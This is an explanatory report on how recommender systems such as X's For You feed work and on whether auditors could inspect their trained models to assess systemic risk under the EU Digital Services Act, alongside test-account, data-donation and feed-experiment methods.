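# Inspecting the Internals of Recommender Systems to Audit Them for Systemic Risk

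## How recommender systems work and what an auditor can be allowed to see

A recommender system is the software that selects and orders the posts, videos or products each user of an online platform sees. Platforms depend on recommenders because nobody could look through everything on offer. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) cites an estimate that people upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Recommenders therefore determine much of what the public reads and watches. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce the harm their recommenders may do to society, and to pay for an independent audit.

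Most research on recommender systems infers how they work from what they show people. An auditor inspecting a system's internals would instead study the trained model itself, to find out what its parameters, the numbers fitted to past user behaviour, represent. Researchers already do this with language models. Whether it would help audit a feed depends on how the feed works and what the platform lets the auditor see.

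What people call "the algorithm" is usually many recommender systems. Meßmer and Degeling count at least six features on YouTube that recommend something, including the homepage, search, autoplay and the Shorts section, and each has its own development team and objectives. An auditor first has to choose which one to examine.

### One request to X's feed

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. It released a rewritten version in January 2026 and added to it in May and August. According to the accompanying description (X, 2026), the system handles a request as follows.

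When a user opens the app, a program called Home Mixer fetches a record of the posts they recently liked, replied to or shared and a list of the accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts for the feed. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix searches the rest of the platform for posts the user might like. Home Mixer adds details such as the text and the author's name to each candidate and removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked. The ranking model scores the remaining posts, a few further steps adjust the scores, and Home Mixer keeps the highest-scoring posts. A last set of filters removes deleted posts, spam and violent material, and a separate module places the advertisements.

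*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the August code, reports that scoring narrows a few thousand candidate posts to 50, of which 35 reach the screen. The extra 15 allow for posts that fail the visibility check after ranking.

### Embeddings and retrieval

Retrieval means quickly finding relevant posts among millions. The platform's databases identify each item by an arbitrary number, such as movie #4200, which carries no information about the movie. *IDs That Mean Something* (Li, Salah and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model that starts from such numbers has to learn what each item is like from records of who interacted with it. The model stores the result as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a user or an item. Training adjusts these lists until items that appeal to the same people tend to have similar ones. The main difficulty in reading a recommender from the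 inside is that no one assigns meanings to the individual numbers in an embedding, and often no single number stands for anything a person could name.

Identifiers that carry some meaning are becoming more common. Li and colleagues cite deployments of "semantic IDs" at Google, Meta and the Chinese video company Kuaishou. These are short sequences of codes, derived mainly from an item's text, images or sound, so that similar items can share part of their identifier. This helps with new items, which have no history to learn from. X's published design instead uses several hash functions, each of which is a formula that turns an ID into a position in the embedding table. Unrelated posts can be assigned the same position, so an auditor who opened the table could not assume that each row describes one post.

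To match users with posts, X uses what engineers call a two-tower model. One neural network, the user tower, turns a user's features and history into an embedding **u**. A second network, the candidate tower, turns each post into an embedding **v** of the same length, *d*. The retrieval score is the dot product of the two lists:

score(u, v) = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d

If embeddings had only two numbers, a user at (0.6, 0.8) and a post at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A post at (0.8, −0.6) would score 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 for the same user, and retrieval would not select it. Real embeddings are longer. The small demonstration model that X released in May uses embeddings of 256 numbers.

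Keeping the towers apart makes retrieval faster. In the usual arrangement, described in Google Cloud's guide to building such a system, the platform computes every item's embedding in advance and stores it in a search index. When a request arrives, only the user's embedding still has to be computed. This separation makes the comparison between user and item crude, so a slower, more precise model ranks the retrieved items afterwards. That model never scores a post that retrieval misses, however well the post would have ranked. An auditor who looked for suppressed content only in the ranker could therefore miss suppression that happens during retrieval.

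### From predicted actions to a ranked list

X's ranker is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model from the AI company xAI. The transformer uses the user's engagement history to predict, for each candidate post, the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions. Eleven of these, such as liking, replying to, sharing or lingering over the post, count in its favour. The other four are signs of dislike: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author, and reporting the post.

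X also built the ranker so that its prediction for a post depends on the user and that post, not on the other candidates in the batch. Someone experimenting on the model could therefore change one item in a user's history, score the same post again, and attribute any difference in the prediction to that change.

A short formula then turns the predictions into one number:

final score = Σ over actions (ranking weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

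The word "weight" has two meanings here. Ranking weights are the few numbers in this formula, which the platform sets. Model weights are the huge number of values inside the transformer, which are learned in training.

X published its working ranking weights on 13 August 2026, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), listed them for a Russian security news site. Some of them were:

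| Predicted action | Ranking weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post, and don't depend directly on how many likes or reports the post has collected. X added a note the next day to correct some readers who had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a large weight it would barely affect the post's score.

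Suppose, for example, that a viewer has a 10% chance of liking post A, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.005% chance of reporting it. The formula gives post A a score of 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0117, or about 0.088. For post B the chances are 4%, 3% and 0.01%, which gives 0.02 + 0.15 − 0.0234, or about 0.147. The viewer is less than half as likely to like B and twice as likely to report it, but B still scores well above A because a reply counts ten times as much as a like. If B is the sort of post that starts quarrels, the ranking weights reward the quarrel, which the model only predicts.

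Platforms tend to change these weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University observed of Twitter's first code release in 2023. An audit's findings are therefore of little use unless they are dated. By early December 2026, the weight on "not interested" had moved from −43.2 to −55.72 and a like counted for 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a practitioner who reads each release.

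### How much of the feed the model decides

X writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system, and that it relies mainly on the transformer. The August code still contains a fair number of hand-written rules, several of which Antipov describes. Each further post by the same author has its score multiplied by a factor that starts from 0.5 and never falls below 0.25, and posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score. A separate component then reorders the list so that neighbouring posts are less alike, and another lifts fresh posts by small accounts towards roughly fifteenth or sixteenth place. Safety labels also affect who sees a post, so one labelled as spam can stay visible to the author's followers but disappear from other users' feeds.

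All of this happens outside the transformer. An auditor with access only to the model might fully explain why it predicted a reply and still be wrong about why the post appeared third in the feed. The auditor also couldn't tell from the model whether a filter had removed a post before scoring began.

### Systemic risk and feedback

Under the DSA, a systemic risk is a society-wide harm that a very large platform may cause or make worse. The law lists four kinds: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and public security; and harm to public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being, including gender-based violence.

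A single recommendation rarely amounts to a systemic risk. One video about strict dieting does most viewers no harm, but forty such videos in a week may harm a fourteen-year-old, and the risk depends on how many teenagers are in that position and what happens to them. Meßmer and Degeling propose that auditors describe the risk as a scenario that specifies who is affected, their characteristics, the harm they suffer, the part of the platform involved and the possible wider effect. They also distinguish the spread of content on a platform from its effect on people, because a feed full of depressing videos does not prove that the feed made anyone depressed.

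Causes are just as hard to identify. If a user sees only opinions they agree with, the ranking may be responsible (the "filter bubble" theory) or the user may have sought out like-minded people (the "echo chamber" theory). Meßmer and Degeling note that research has found both to be much less common than people once feared, and that exposure to opposing views may polarise people.

Users and the system shape each other, so the problem keeps changing. X's model learns what is relevant from records of engagement, which mostly cover posts the feed had already shown, since users can't like a post they never saw. If the feed shows slightly more of some type of post, it collects more clicks on that type, and the next round of training may treat those clicks as evidence of demand. One user's reactions can also change other people's feeds. Antipov reports that, according to X, a negative reaction mainly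 affects recommendations to people who behave similarly.

Engagement can also be a poor guide to what people want. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a Stanford-led study which found that X's feed treats outrage as interest and fills with posts that provoke it. In a feedback loop of this kind, an angry reply today would bring more such posts tomorrow. Meßmer and Degeling describe an older case at Facebook, which introduced emoji reactions in 2016, including an angry face, and then began to count them five times as heavily as a like. Critics blamed the change for spreading misinformation and violent content, and when Facebook eventually reversed this one setting, users received less problematic material. Examining a trained model on a single day shows such a loop at only one moment and gives little idea of where it is heading.

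### Five kinds of access

How much of this an auditor can do depends on the access the platform gives. The table shows what each kind of access could contribute to investigating the worry about dieting videos and teenagers.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The feed as users or test accounts see it | How often dieting videos reach accounts that pose as teenagers |
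| Platform data | Records of what real users saw and did | How many real teenagers saw a great many of them |
| Documents and staff | Internal studies, risk assessments, interviews with engineers | Whether the company looked into the problem and what it found |
| Source code and settings | The programs, filters and ranking weights | Whether any rule limits such videos for minors, and which actions raise a post's score |
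| Model weights with activations | The trained model and the numbers it computes while processing an input | Whether the model represents age or dieting, and whether its predictions depend on them |

Auditing researchers often call the first kind of access "black-box" and the last two "white-box", and use "outside-the-box" for documentation and details of how a company runs its system. Meßmer and Degeling put code, user data and trained models under one heading. Separating them is better because a platform can release one and withhold the others, as X has done. In a companion file, *Phoenix*, X describes its published code as representative of the model it uses internally, apart from certain scaling optimisations. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* points out that the final trained model and its training data are missing.

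Nearly all existing audits rely on outputs. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) argue in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that outputs can show how a system behaves but not why. They cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which involved reading source code directly, and that one did not concern a recommender system. Meßmer and Degeling warn that an auditor cannot assess systemic risks from code alone, because the risks depend on how people use the platform. The same objection applies at least as strongly to a trained model. Model weights are also of little use by themselves, because the auditor must run the model to obtain activations. For those activations to be informative about real teenagers, the auditor must run the model on realistic histories, and so still needs platform data.

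The question is therefore whether model weights and activations could give an auditor evidence about a systemic risk that outputs, platform data, documents and code could not give, or could give only with less certainty. An auditor who found a "dieting" pattern inside a ranking model would still have to show that the pattern changes what the model predicts, that the change remains after the later ranking weights and filters are applied, and that it alters what large numbers of teenagers see.

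## What the law requires an audit to show

Under the DSA, which the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted in 2022, an auditor has to decide whether a platform has met its legal duties, including the duties to assess systemic risk (Article 34) and reduce it (Article 35). The auditor does not have to prove that a feed has harmed anyone. A platform can fail its audit for never looking for the risk, even if it has hurt nobody, and it can pass while its feed still does some harm if it studied that harm carefully and took effective steps against it. Evidence from inside a ranking model is useful to an audit only so far as it helps the auditor judge whether the platform has met one of these duties.

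### The duties to assess and reduce risk

Under Article 34, a platform must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" any systemic risk in the EU that stems from the design of its service or the way people use it. It must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must consider how severe and probable each risk is. The spread of illegal content counts as a risk in itself. Risks to rights, elections and health include "actual or foreseeable" negative effects, so a platform must assess them even if no one has yet proved harm.

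Article 34(2)(a) requires the platform to take into account "whether and how" the design of its recommender systems influences any of the risks. The platform must do the same for its content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and data practices, and must also consider deliberate manipulation, for instance by fake accounts.

The word "how" matters a great deal for internal inspection, because Article 34 does not fix the level of detail. A platform could describe the product, explaining that the feed favours videos that people watch to the end, and that people tend to watch alarming videos to the end. Or it could describe the model, showing that the ranker predicts longer viewing of such videos when a user's history suggests distress. The nearest thing to a standard is in recital 90. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, which guide its interpretation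 but create no duties of their own. This one recommends that platforms test their assumptions with the groups most affected and use the "best available information and scientific insights". If methods for reading models become reliable, one could argue that this phrase covers them, but the DSA does not mention them.

Platforms must keep the documents behind a risk assessment for at least three years and give them to regulators on request. If a platform's engineers had studied the ranker's internals for the assessment, a regulator could ask for that study without needing access to the model.

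Article 35 requires measures against the identified risks that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", with particular attention to the measures' effects on fundamental rights. The platform chooses from a list of possible measures, including age verification, interface changes, and testing and adapting its recommender systems. Recital 94 gives the example of reducing biases that lead to discrimination against vulnerable people, especially where a system personalises on sensitive data such as health or religion. An auditor applying this example would want to know whether the model had inferred a user's illness from their clicks, even if the platform never asked about it.

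The audit also covers two narrower duties on recommenders. Article 27 requires platforms to publish the main parameters of their recommender systems. *DSA decoded # 10* (2026), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, interprets this as not requiring them to publish every parameter or how they weight each one. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that does not use profiling. An internal check of this option could be quite simple. If the "unprofiled" feed still passes an embedding built from the user's history to the ranker, the platform has a compliance problem, whatever the feed looks like from outside.

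### The yearly audit

Article 37 requires each very large platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers all of the DSA's third chapter and any codes of conduct the platform has joined. The recommender is therefore one of many subjects, alongside complaints, reports of illegal content and advertising archives.

The auditor's conclusion on each duty can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative conclusion on a legal duty makes the overall opinion on those duties negative. The auditor then recommends ways to comply, and the platform has one month to adopt a plan or justify its refusal. If the auditor could not examine some element, the report must explain why. This rule could matter for internal inspection, because an auditor who thought a conclusion impossible without access to the model, and did not get it, would have to say so in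 the report.

Under Article 42, the platform must publish the audit report, its risk assessment and its mitigation measures within three months of receiving the audit report. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes this year's documents as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Platforms may remove confidential information from the public version if they send regulators the full text and their reasons for the removals. Findings about the inside of a ranking model would be obvious candidates for removal, so the public might read the conclusion without the evidence.

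### How sure the auditor must be

The DSA gives few instructions on method. In February 2023, Meßmer and Degeling feared "audit-washing", in which platforms use weak audits to make their practices look legitimate. The same month, Verfassungsblog (2023) argued that regulators still had to make the recommender duties workable. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) supplied some of the missing instructions. A delegated regulation is a set of detailed, binding rules that the Commission makes under a power in the parent law. The Commission adopted this one in October 2023 and published it in February 2024.

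The auditor must reach each conclusion with a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as "high but not absolute". The auditor first estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. This can happen because the service or the duty is inherently difficult, because the platform's own checks miss a mistake, or because the auditor misses it too. Mistakes in recommenders are hard for an auditor to detect because every user sees something different and the platform keeps updating the system. The regulation's recitals mention both facts as reasons to design suitable tests.

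Several of its rules would apply directly to an inspection of a model:

- **The copy has to be faithful.** The regulation counts an error in the testing environment as a "misstatement" by the platform, whether or not the platform intended it. If the auditor received an older or smaller model than the one serving users, that difference could invalidate the findings.
- **The inputs have to be representative.** Where an auditor relies on a sample, it must reflect personalisation and, as appropriate, groups such as minors. Activations recorded from a thousand random user histories might include almost no fourteen-year-olds in distress.
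- **The audit covers a period.** Each audit begins where the previous one stopped, and samples must take account of relevant changes to the service in between. X changed its ranking weights between August and December 2026, so an inspection on one day in August would leave much of the year uncovered.

The auditor bases the audit criteria on benchmarks that the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. Suppose a platform's benchmark is that dieting videos make up less than 5% of what teenagers watch. An auditor who measures 4%, but believes the limit should be 1%, may still conclude "positive with comments". Internal evidence could more easily show that a platform had missed its benchmark than that the benchmark was too lax. However, the auditor isn't wholly bound by the platform's choice, because the regulation separately requires the auditor to judge whether the platform identified its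 risks appropriately and whether its measures are effective.

### What counts as a test, and when an auditor must run one

The regulation defines a test as "measurements, experiments or other checks, including checks of algorithmic systems", through which the auditor assesses compliance. This definition does not restrict the auditor to outputs. Training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property such as a user's age group from the model's internal numbers, is a measurement. Ablation, removing or neutralising part of a system to see what changes, is an experiment. Both seem to fit the definition, although the regulation names neither.

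An auditor may run such a test but does not always have to. Article 10(5) of the regulation requires the auditor to test the platform's internal controls, the processes by which the platform checks itself. It also requires "substantive analytical procedures" for every duty, which in practice means analysing information such as logs, documents and records of how engineers work. The auditor must test the recommender itself only if they have reasonable doubts or consider such a test necessary. These doubts may come from the auditor's own scepticism, from official reports and guidance, or from events during the audit, such as a crisis.

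The recitals go further than the binding rules. Recital 30 recommends that methods for auditing algorithmic systems include tests, and mentions independently reproducing accuracy figures, running simulations, scraping data and trying to make the live system fail. Recital 25 discusses recommenders that use large language models, and recommends combining several methods where the platform's own controls are weak. Because the recitals are not binding, an auditor who finds the paperwork convincing probably does not have to examine the model itself.

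Two other passages provide the best legal support for internal inspection. Article 13 requires the auditor to analyse how the platform assessed factors such as recommender design, and "to what extent such factors influence the risks". This could require the auditor to make its own estimate, or only to check the platform's. Either way, the auditor or the platform has to state whether these factors contribute to the risks and by how much, so a list of concerns would not be enough. Article 14 requires a comparison of how the platform addressed the risks before and after each measure. If a platform retrained its ranker to stop promoting self-harm videos, it would be natural to compare the old and new models.

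### Changes in 2025 and 2026

These rules have hardly changed. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists the DSA as in force, with a March 2026 correction that does not concern the English text. The European Commission's audit regulation also remains in force in its version of 2 February 2024, and its only listed change is a correction of March 2024. In 2025 the Commission added detailed rules on researchers' access to platform data, but these do not govern the yearly audit.

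Two larger legislative proposals might affect audits indirectly. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Commission package of November 2025 that would amend the EU's data protection law, its cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act. The package would not amend the DSA, but data protection law affects what an auditor may do with real users' histories. On 11 November 2026 the Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act. According to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026), it would replace an older directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty specific obligations. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on it.

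### Who may demand access

The DSA gives different groups different rights to examine how a platform produces its feed. In the table, "national regulator" means the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the platform has its main EU establishment.

| Who asks | Legal basis | What the platform must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Independent auditor | DSA Article 37(2); audit regulation, Article 5 | Necessary data, documents, premises and staff, and access to IT systems and testing environments |
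| National regulator or Commission | DSA Article 40(1) | Data necessary to monitor and assess compliance |
| National regulator or Commission | DSA Article 40(3) | An explanation of the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithmic systems |
| Commission | DSA Article 69 | Entry to premises, copies of records, and access to and explanations of IT systems and algorithms |
| Commission | DSA Article 72 | Access to databases and algorithms, with explanations |

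Article 40(4) lets researchers vetted by a national regulator obtain data, but only to study systemic risks and their mitigation, and it does not mention algorithms.

On paper, the regulation gives auditors broad access. The platform must provide the help an auditor needs to run tests, and the regulation's recitals suggest that the platform's engineers operate the test environment and explain how it works. The recitals also rule out any attempt by the platform to influence the auditor's choice of methods. An auditor could therefore ask to run experiments on the platform's own machines, without taking a copy of the model.

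The Commission has stronger powers because it can compel platforms to cooperate. Under Article 69, a platform must submit to an inspection if the Commission orders one by formal decision, and it can be fined for refusing. Article 72 covers continued monitoring and lets the Commission order a platform to retain documents. Under both articles the Commission may bring in outside experts, so it would not need its own specialists in reading neural networks. Under a recital in the published *Digital Services Act*, the Commission should rotate the auditors it appoints.

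### Whether the wording reaches weights and activations

None of these provisions mentions model weights or activations. The DSA defines "recommender system" but not "data" or "algorithm". Regulators can demand explanations, the Commission can order access to algorithms, and auditors are entitled to necessary access to IT systems and testing environments. It is unsettled whether any of this includes access to a trained model.

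The term "algorithms" arguably includes a ranker's weights. The code X has published cannot reproduce X's feed without the trained model, which X withheld. If "algorithms" meant only code, the Commission would receive the instructions for a calculation without most of the numbers. Recital 96 also lists "training data and algorithms" among the things regulators may require where appropriate. It would be strange if the law let regulators obtain the training data and the program that processed it, but not the resulting weights.

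A platform could argue that it need not open its models, because the legislators listed data, databases, algorithms and IT systems but not models. It could add that Article 40(3) already deals with the logic of recommenders by requiring an explanation. It would surely also argue that opening the model is unnecessary if exposure records and internal studies answer the auditor's question. When regulators use data obtained under Article 40(1), they must also take due account of trade secrets and the security of the service. The law firm Freshfields considers the scope of Articles 40 and 72 "intentionally broad" and thinks it may cover technical documentation and the datasets used to train, deploy and assess recommenders. It does not list trained models, and it calls the necessity requirement "a subjective test". This is only one firm's opinion, but it indicates that a dispute would probably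 start over whether the articles cover trained models and whether access to them is necessary.

The case for access to a recommender's weights looks strong under Articles 69 and 72, which grant access to algorithms outright. The case is nearly as strong for auditors, since a working test environment for a recommender must contain the trained model. Under Article 40(1), the case depends on reading "data" in light of recital 96. Article 40(3), taken alone, gives a right to an explanation of the system but not to examine it.

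A platform's ranker computes vast quantities of activations each second, but the platform has little reason to store them, so a request for existing data would probably return nothing. An auditor can instead use its right to carry out tests, since this kind of test records activations. A regulator relying on Article 40(1) would find it harder to obtain them, because that paragraph does not expressly require platforms to create new data.

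### Ofcom's powers in the United Kingdom

British law is clearer on this last point. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can require a company to obtain or generate information, as well as hand over what it already holds. Ofcom can also demand remote access to watch a service's systems and algorithms operate in real time, or to view test results. An order to run a ranking model on ten thousand specified user histories and record certain activations looks very much like an order to generate information. This too is an interpretation, because the Act does not mention weights or activations either.

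The UK has no equivalent of the DSA's compulsory yearly audit. Ofcom can instead commission a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom it appoints or approves and the company pays, and it can inspect premises and conduct audits itself. An inspection of a recommender's internals would therefore happen in the UK only if Ofcom chose to have one. The EU requires an audit every year, but the platform selects the auditor, who may decide that no test of the model is necessary.

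### From legal duties to questions of fact

Nobody can measure "serious negative consequences" for mental well-being directly, so Meßmer and Degeling use risk scenarios. In one, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of TikTok, the recommender behind the "For You" feed shows far too many videos about self-harm to a person in their early twenties who is going through a personal crisis. This may worsen a wider mental health crisis among young adults. Research may already support some parts of a scenario, while others are hypotheses for the audit to test.

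Combined with the legal duties, this scenario produces at least six questions:

- How many users in a crisis receive these videos, and how many does each one receive? (Article 34, on probability and severity)
- How much of that exposure comes from the recommender, and how much from what the users search for or whom they follow? (Article 34(2)(a), and Article 13 of the audit regulation)
- Does the system respond to signs of the crisis itself, or only to the fact that the user watched similar videos before? (the "how" in Article 34(2))
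- Did the company investigate this, and did it look in the right places? (the duty of diligence in Article 34)
- After the company changed something, did exposure fall among these users in particular, and did anything else fall with it? (Article 35, and Article 14 of the audit regulation)
- Did the videos make anyone worse? (Article 34, on negative effects)

Internal inspection is most useful for answering the third question. Two feeds could show a distressed user the same forty videos for different reasons. In one, the model may have learned that people who watch a self-harm video tend to watch another. In the other, it may have learned to recognise distress from late-night use and sad music, and may recommend such videos to people who never sought them. These feeds would need different remedies, since limiting repetition might be enough for the first but would not stop the second from recommending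 the videos to new vulnerable users. However, a platform could claim that a much less detailed account of its recommender satisfies Article 34, and the law sets no precise standard for when an auditor should reject that account.

Inspection could help answer the second and fifth questions, but not fully. An auditor might disable the part of a model that responds to distress and find that the model then ranks self-harm videos lower. To learn what this meant for users, the auditor would still need to know what else the feed would have shown them. Inspecting the model can't answer the sixth question, which requires psychological research on people.

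Meßmer and Degeling's other scenarios show a further difficulty with the fifth question. Some people post about living with mental illness to help others, and a platform that suppresses the whole subject may silence them. A measure could therefore cut exposure to self-harm videos and still fail to comply with Article 35, which requires particular attention to fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. An auditor would need to check whether the model, or the filter around it, can distinguish videos that encourage self-harm from videos about recovery.

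No audit could examine every scenario of this kind. Article 34 requires platforms to consider severity and probability, and risk managers often multiply the two. Meßmer and Degeling reject this method because they think nobody can determine the probability of such harms objectively, and that putting a number on a person's damaged self-esteem borders on cynical. They would instead sort scenarios into "high" and "normal" priority according to how many people the harm affects, whether anyone can reverse or remedy it, and whether the platform has already acted. They have no "low" category because they consider threats to fundamental rights too serious for one. They would give high priority, for example, to a recommender that spreads false medical claims until a few people poison themselves, because the damage would be irreversible. An auditor looking only at averages across the platform could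 easily miss so few cases.

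## What outputs and platform data reveal

People outside the platforms study feeds by running test accounts, asking users to share copies of their data, or altering volunteers' feeds and measuring what changes. These methods can already answer some of the six questions about a distressed user and self-harm videos, so internal inspection is worth the effort only if it helps answer the rest.

### Test accounts

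A "sock puppet" is a test account that an auditor runs to imitate a user. The auditor creates accounts that differ in only one factor, such as the videos they watch, and attributes any systematic difference between their feeds to that factor.

*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), which used 25 accounts posing as users aged 22 to 25, illustrates how much care this takes. The researchers worked roughly as follows:

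1. They assigned each account a political leaning.
2. They trained the account by having it search for and watch political videos from prominent channels on its side. They matched the channels on the two sides so that they would not mistake popularity for politics.
3. They checked that the training had worked, by collecting about 60 recommended videos per account and labelling each as left-leaning, right-leaning, neutral or non-political. TikTok plays videos as they load, and each play could have trained the account further, so they found a way to collect recommendations without playing them.
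4. Only then did they compare what the accounts saw, in this case the comments under videos.

The matching was approximate. Of the two political influencers, David Pakman had about 856,000 followers and Ben Shapiro had about 2.7 million. Without the third step, an auditor who found no difference between the feeds could not tell whether the recommender was even-handed or the training run had failed.

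*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) applies the method on a much larger scale, in 323 experiments with accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia. The accounts watched about 394,000 videos between 30 April and 11 November 2024. Those trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their party than those trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more recommendations from the opposing side. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for likes, views and other public measures of popularity.

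This is good evidence that TikTok's live system treated the two kinds of account differently, but the reason is unknown. TikTok's ranker may have learned that Republican videos hold people's attention longer, which outsiders can't see. Republican supporters may have posted more videos that suited the format, or someone at the company may have set a rule. The feeds could look the same in all three cases.

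*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier test-account studies and found that their results were hard to reproduce and held only briefly. In its own tests, watching some videos for longer personalised the feed most, and following accounts had the next largest effect. Liking videos at random led TikTok to try a wider range of topics. However, the accounts used TikTok's website, and the activity data that TikTok provides under data protection law listed no explicit actions, such as likes, made there. The recommender may therefore have ignored the likes. From the feed alone, an auditor can't distinguish a recommender that gives likes little weight from one that never received them.

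Most earlier studies used the website because it is easier to automate, although people worry about the phone app. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) developed a way to run test accounts in the app and used it to examine the "Not Interested" button, which many users suspect does little. According to the paper, an audit may detect a change after someone presses the button that is still much smaller than the user expected. An auditor judging whether such a control is an "effective" measure under Article 35 would have to decide how large a change is enough.

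Test accounts can help show whether the system responds to signs of a crisis or only to similar videos watched before, even though this is the question for which inspection seemed most useful. An auditor could have one account watch self-harm videos and another watch only sad music videos late at night. If the second account began to receive self-harm videos, the system could not be responding only to similar videos watched before. The auditor would still not know whether the model had learned something like distress or only that the audiences for the two kinds of video overlap. The auditor would also have to guess in advance that sad music mattered, and a recommender may respond to combinations of signals that nobody would think to try.

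The other difficulty is that nobody knows how many real people resemble a test account, which has no friends, no earlier activity and a scripted viewing pattern. Auditors can use one to show that a feed can send someone forty dieting videos in a week, but not to measure how many fourteen-year-olds receive that many.

### Donated user data

In data donation, researchers ask real users to volunteer a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives everyone the right to that copy.

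*Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) is a fairly typical example. The researchers surveyed 1,590 TikTok users, classified 27% as highly likely to be addicted to the app, and invited all 1,590 to donate their data. Volunteers requested their data file through the app and uploaded it to a website that removed private messages and internet addresses. The researchers then looked up the videos in each history and compared what people had watched with their survey answers, a comparison that test accounts cannot provide.

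Of the 1,590 people invited, 430 signed up, but 203 of those never came back, most likely because of privacy worries. That left at most 227, or about one in seven of those invited. If the people who drop out differ from those who stay, the sample can mislead badly. Suppose researchers invite 1,000 teenagers, 100 of whom see a great many dieting videos, and those 100 are half as likely as the rest to donate their histories, at 7% rather than 14%. The researchers would receive 7 histories from the heavily exposed teenagers and 126 from the others, so they would estimate that about 5% of teenagers were heavily exposed when the true figure was 10%. A larger sample would not correct this error, because it comes from who donates.

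The files are also incomplete. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025) compared what three platforms supply. YouTube provided a user's whole watch history but not their likes, TikTok provided about six months of watch history, and Instagram provided two weeks at most. A two-week history could hardly show how a teenager's feed changes over a school year. TikTok's history gives a link to each video and the time the user started watching it, so researchers may have to estimate how long someone watched from the gap before the next video. The history does not record why TikTok chose each video.

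TikTok offers users explanations of why it recommended particular videos. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) describes an earlier test-account study which found that a significant number of these explanations made no sense, so auditors should be wary of them. It also describes a more promising approach, in which researchers combined donated browsing histories with automated accounts to study how far TikTok follows a user's known interests and how far it tries out new subjects. An account that replays a real person's history is more realistic than one that follows a script, but it reproduces only the behaviour recorded in that history.

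### Experiments on real people's feeds

To learn whether a feed changes people, researchers have to vary the feed and compare people who are otherwise alike. Random assignment makes this possible, and two recent experiments on X used it without the company's help.

For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited American Democrats and Republicans shortly before the 2024 election. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed whenever they opened it and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model on the server scored each political post on eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four counted as polarising. After three days of ordinary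 use, the system reordered some participants' feeds for a week.

In one experiment with 727 people, the extension pushed these posts far down the feeds of the treatment group, who saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. The treatment group then rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In a parallel experiment with 529 people, the extension inserted extra polarising posts, and ratings fell by 2.48 degrees (interval 0.17 to 4.79). The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American hostility between parties. Still, both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. Participants who saw fewer such posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

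About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their use of X, so their answers are less likely to reflect what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that the team removed nothing from anyone's feed. An auditor can therefore use an experiment to test a milder measure than deletion, which matters because Article 35 requires attention to freedom of expression.

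The experiment provides evidence of how the posts affect people, but it doesn't establish that X's ranker promotes them. The control group saw X's ordinary feed, and the researchers had no version of X without the ranker for comparison. Piccardi and colleagues suspect that the ranker amplifies polarising posts, since political posts attract more engagement than others. However, they found that polarising political posts received no more engagement than moderate ones, so the ranker may favour politics without favouring hostility. Someone able to run the model could test this by scoring pairs of political posts that differ mainly in tone. The researchers couldn't run it or see which posts X had considered and rejected, so they had to take the extra polarising posts from other participants' feeds.

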